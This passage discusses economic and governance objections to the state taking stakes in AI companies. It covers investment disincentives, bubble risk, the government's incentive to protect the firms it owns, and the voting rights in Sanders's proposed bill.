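An early claim can discourage the investment whose returns it is meant to share. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a start-up for a one in ten chance of $200 million, an expected return of $20 million. If he expects the state to take half of any successful company's shares, his expected return falls to $10 million and he has no reason to take the risk. Korinek and Lockwood think a surprise levy on existing wealth would do less harm than a permanent tax on ordinary returns to capital, but they call the levy impractical because investors would fear another.

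The government might also buy into the wrong companies or at the wrong time. The Congressional Research Service compares AI spending with the railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom of the 1990s, both of which ended in a fall in share prices. The Nasdaq index took 15 years to regain its peak of March 2000. If businesses that use AI end up making most of the profit, a stake in AI developers would miss that profit. A fund that held the whole stock market would capture more of it and still have a large stake in AI, since eight large technology companies make up more than 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500 index of American shares.

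A state that owns part of an AI company also has a reason to protect it. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial interest in its growth. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the state would have an incentive never to let the companies fail. Sanders's ban on bailouts answers part of this objection, but a government can also help a company with contracts, permits or lenient safety rules. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits.

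The voting rights in Sanders's bill raise a larger problem. They would let the public block harmful decisions, but a president who had filled the board with allies could use them to influence every large AI company at once. Shares without votes would reduce that danger but leave the founders in control, which Sanders wants to change.
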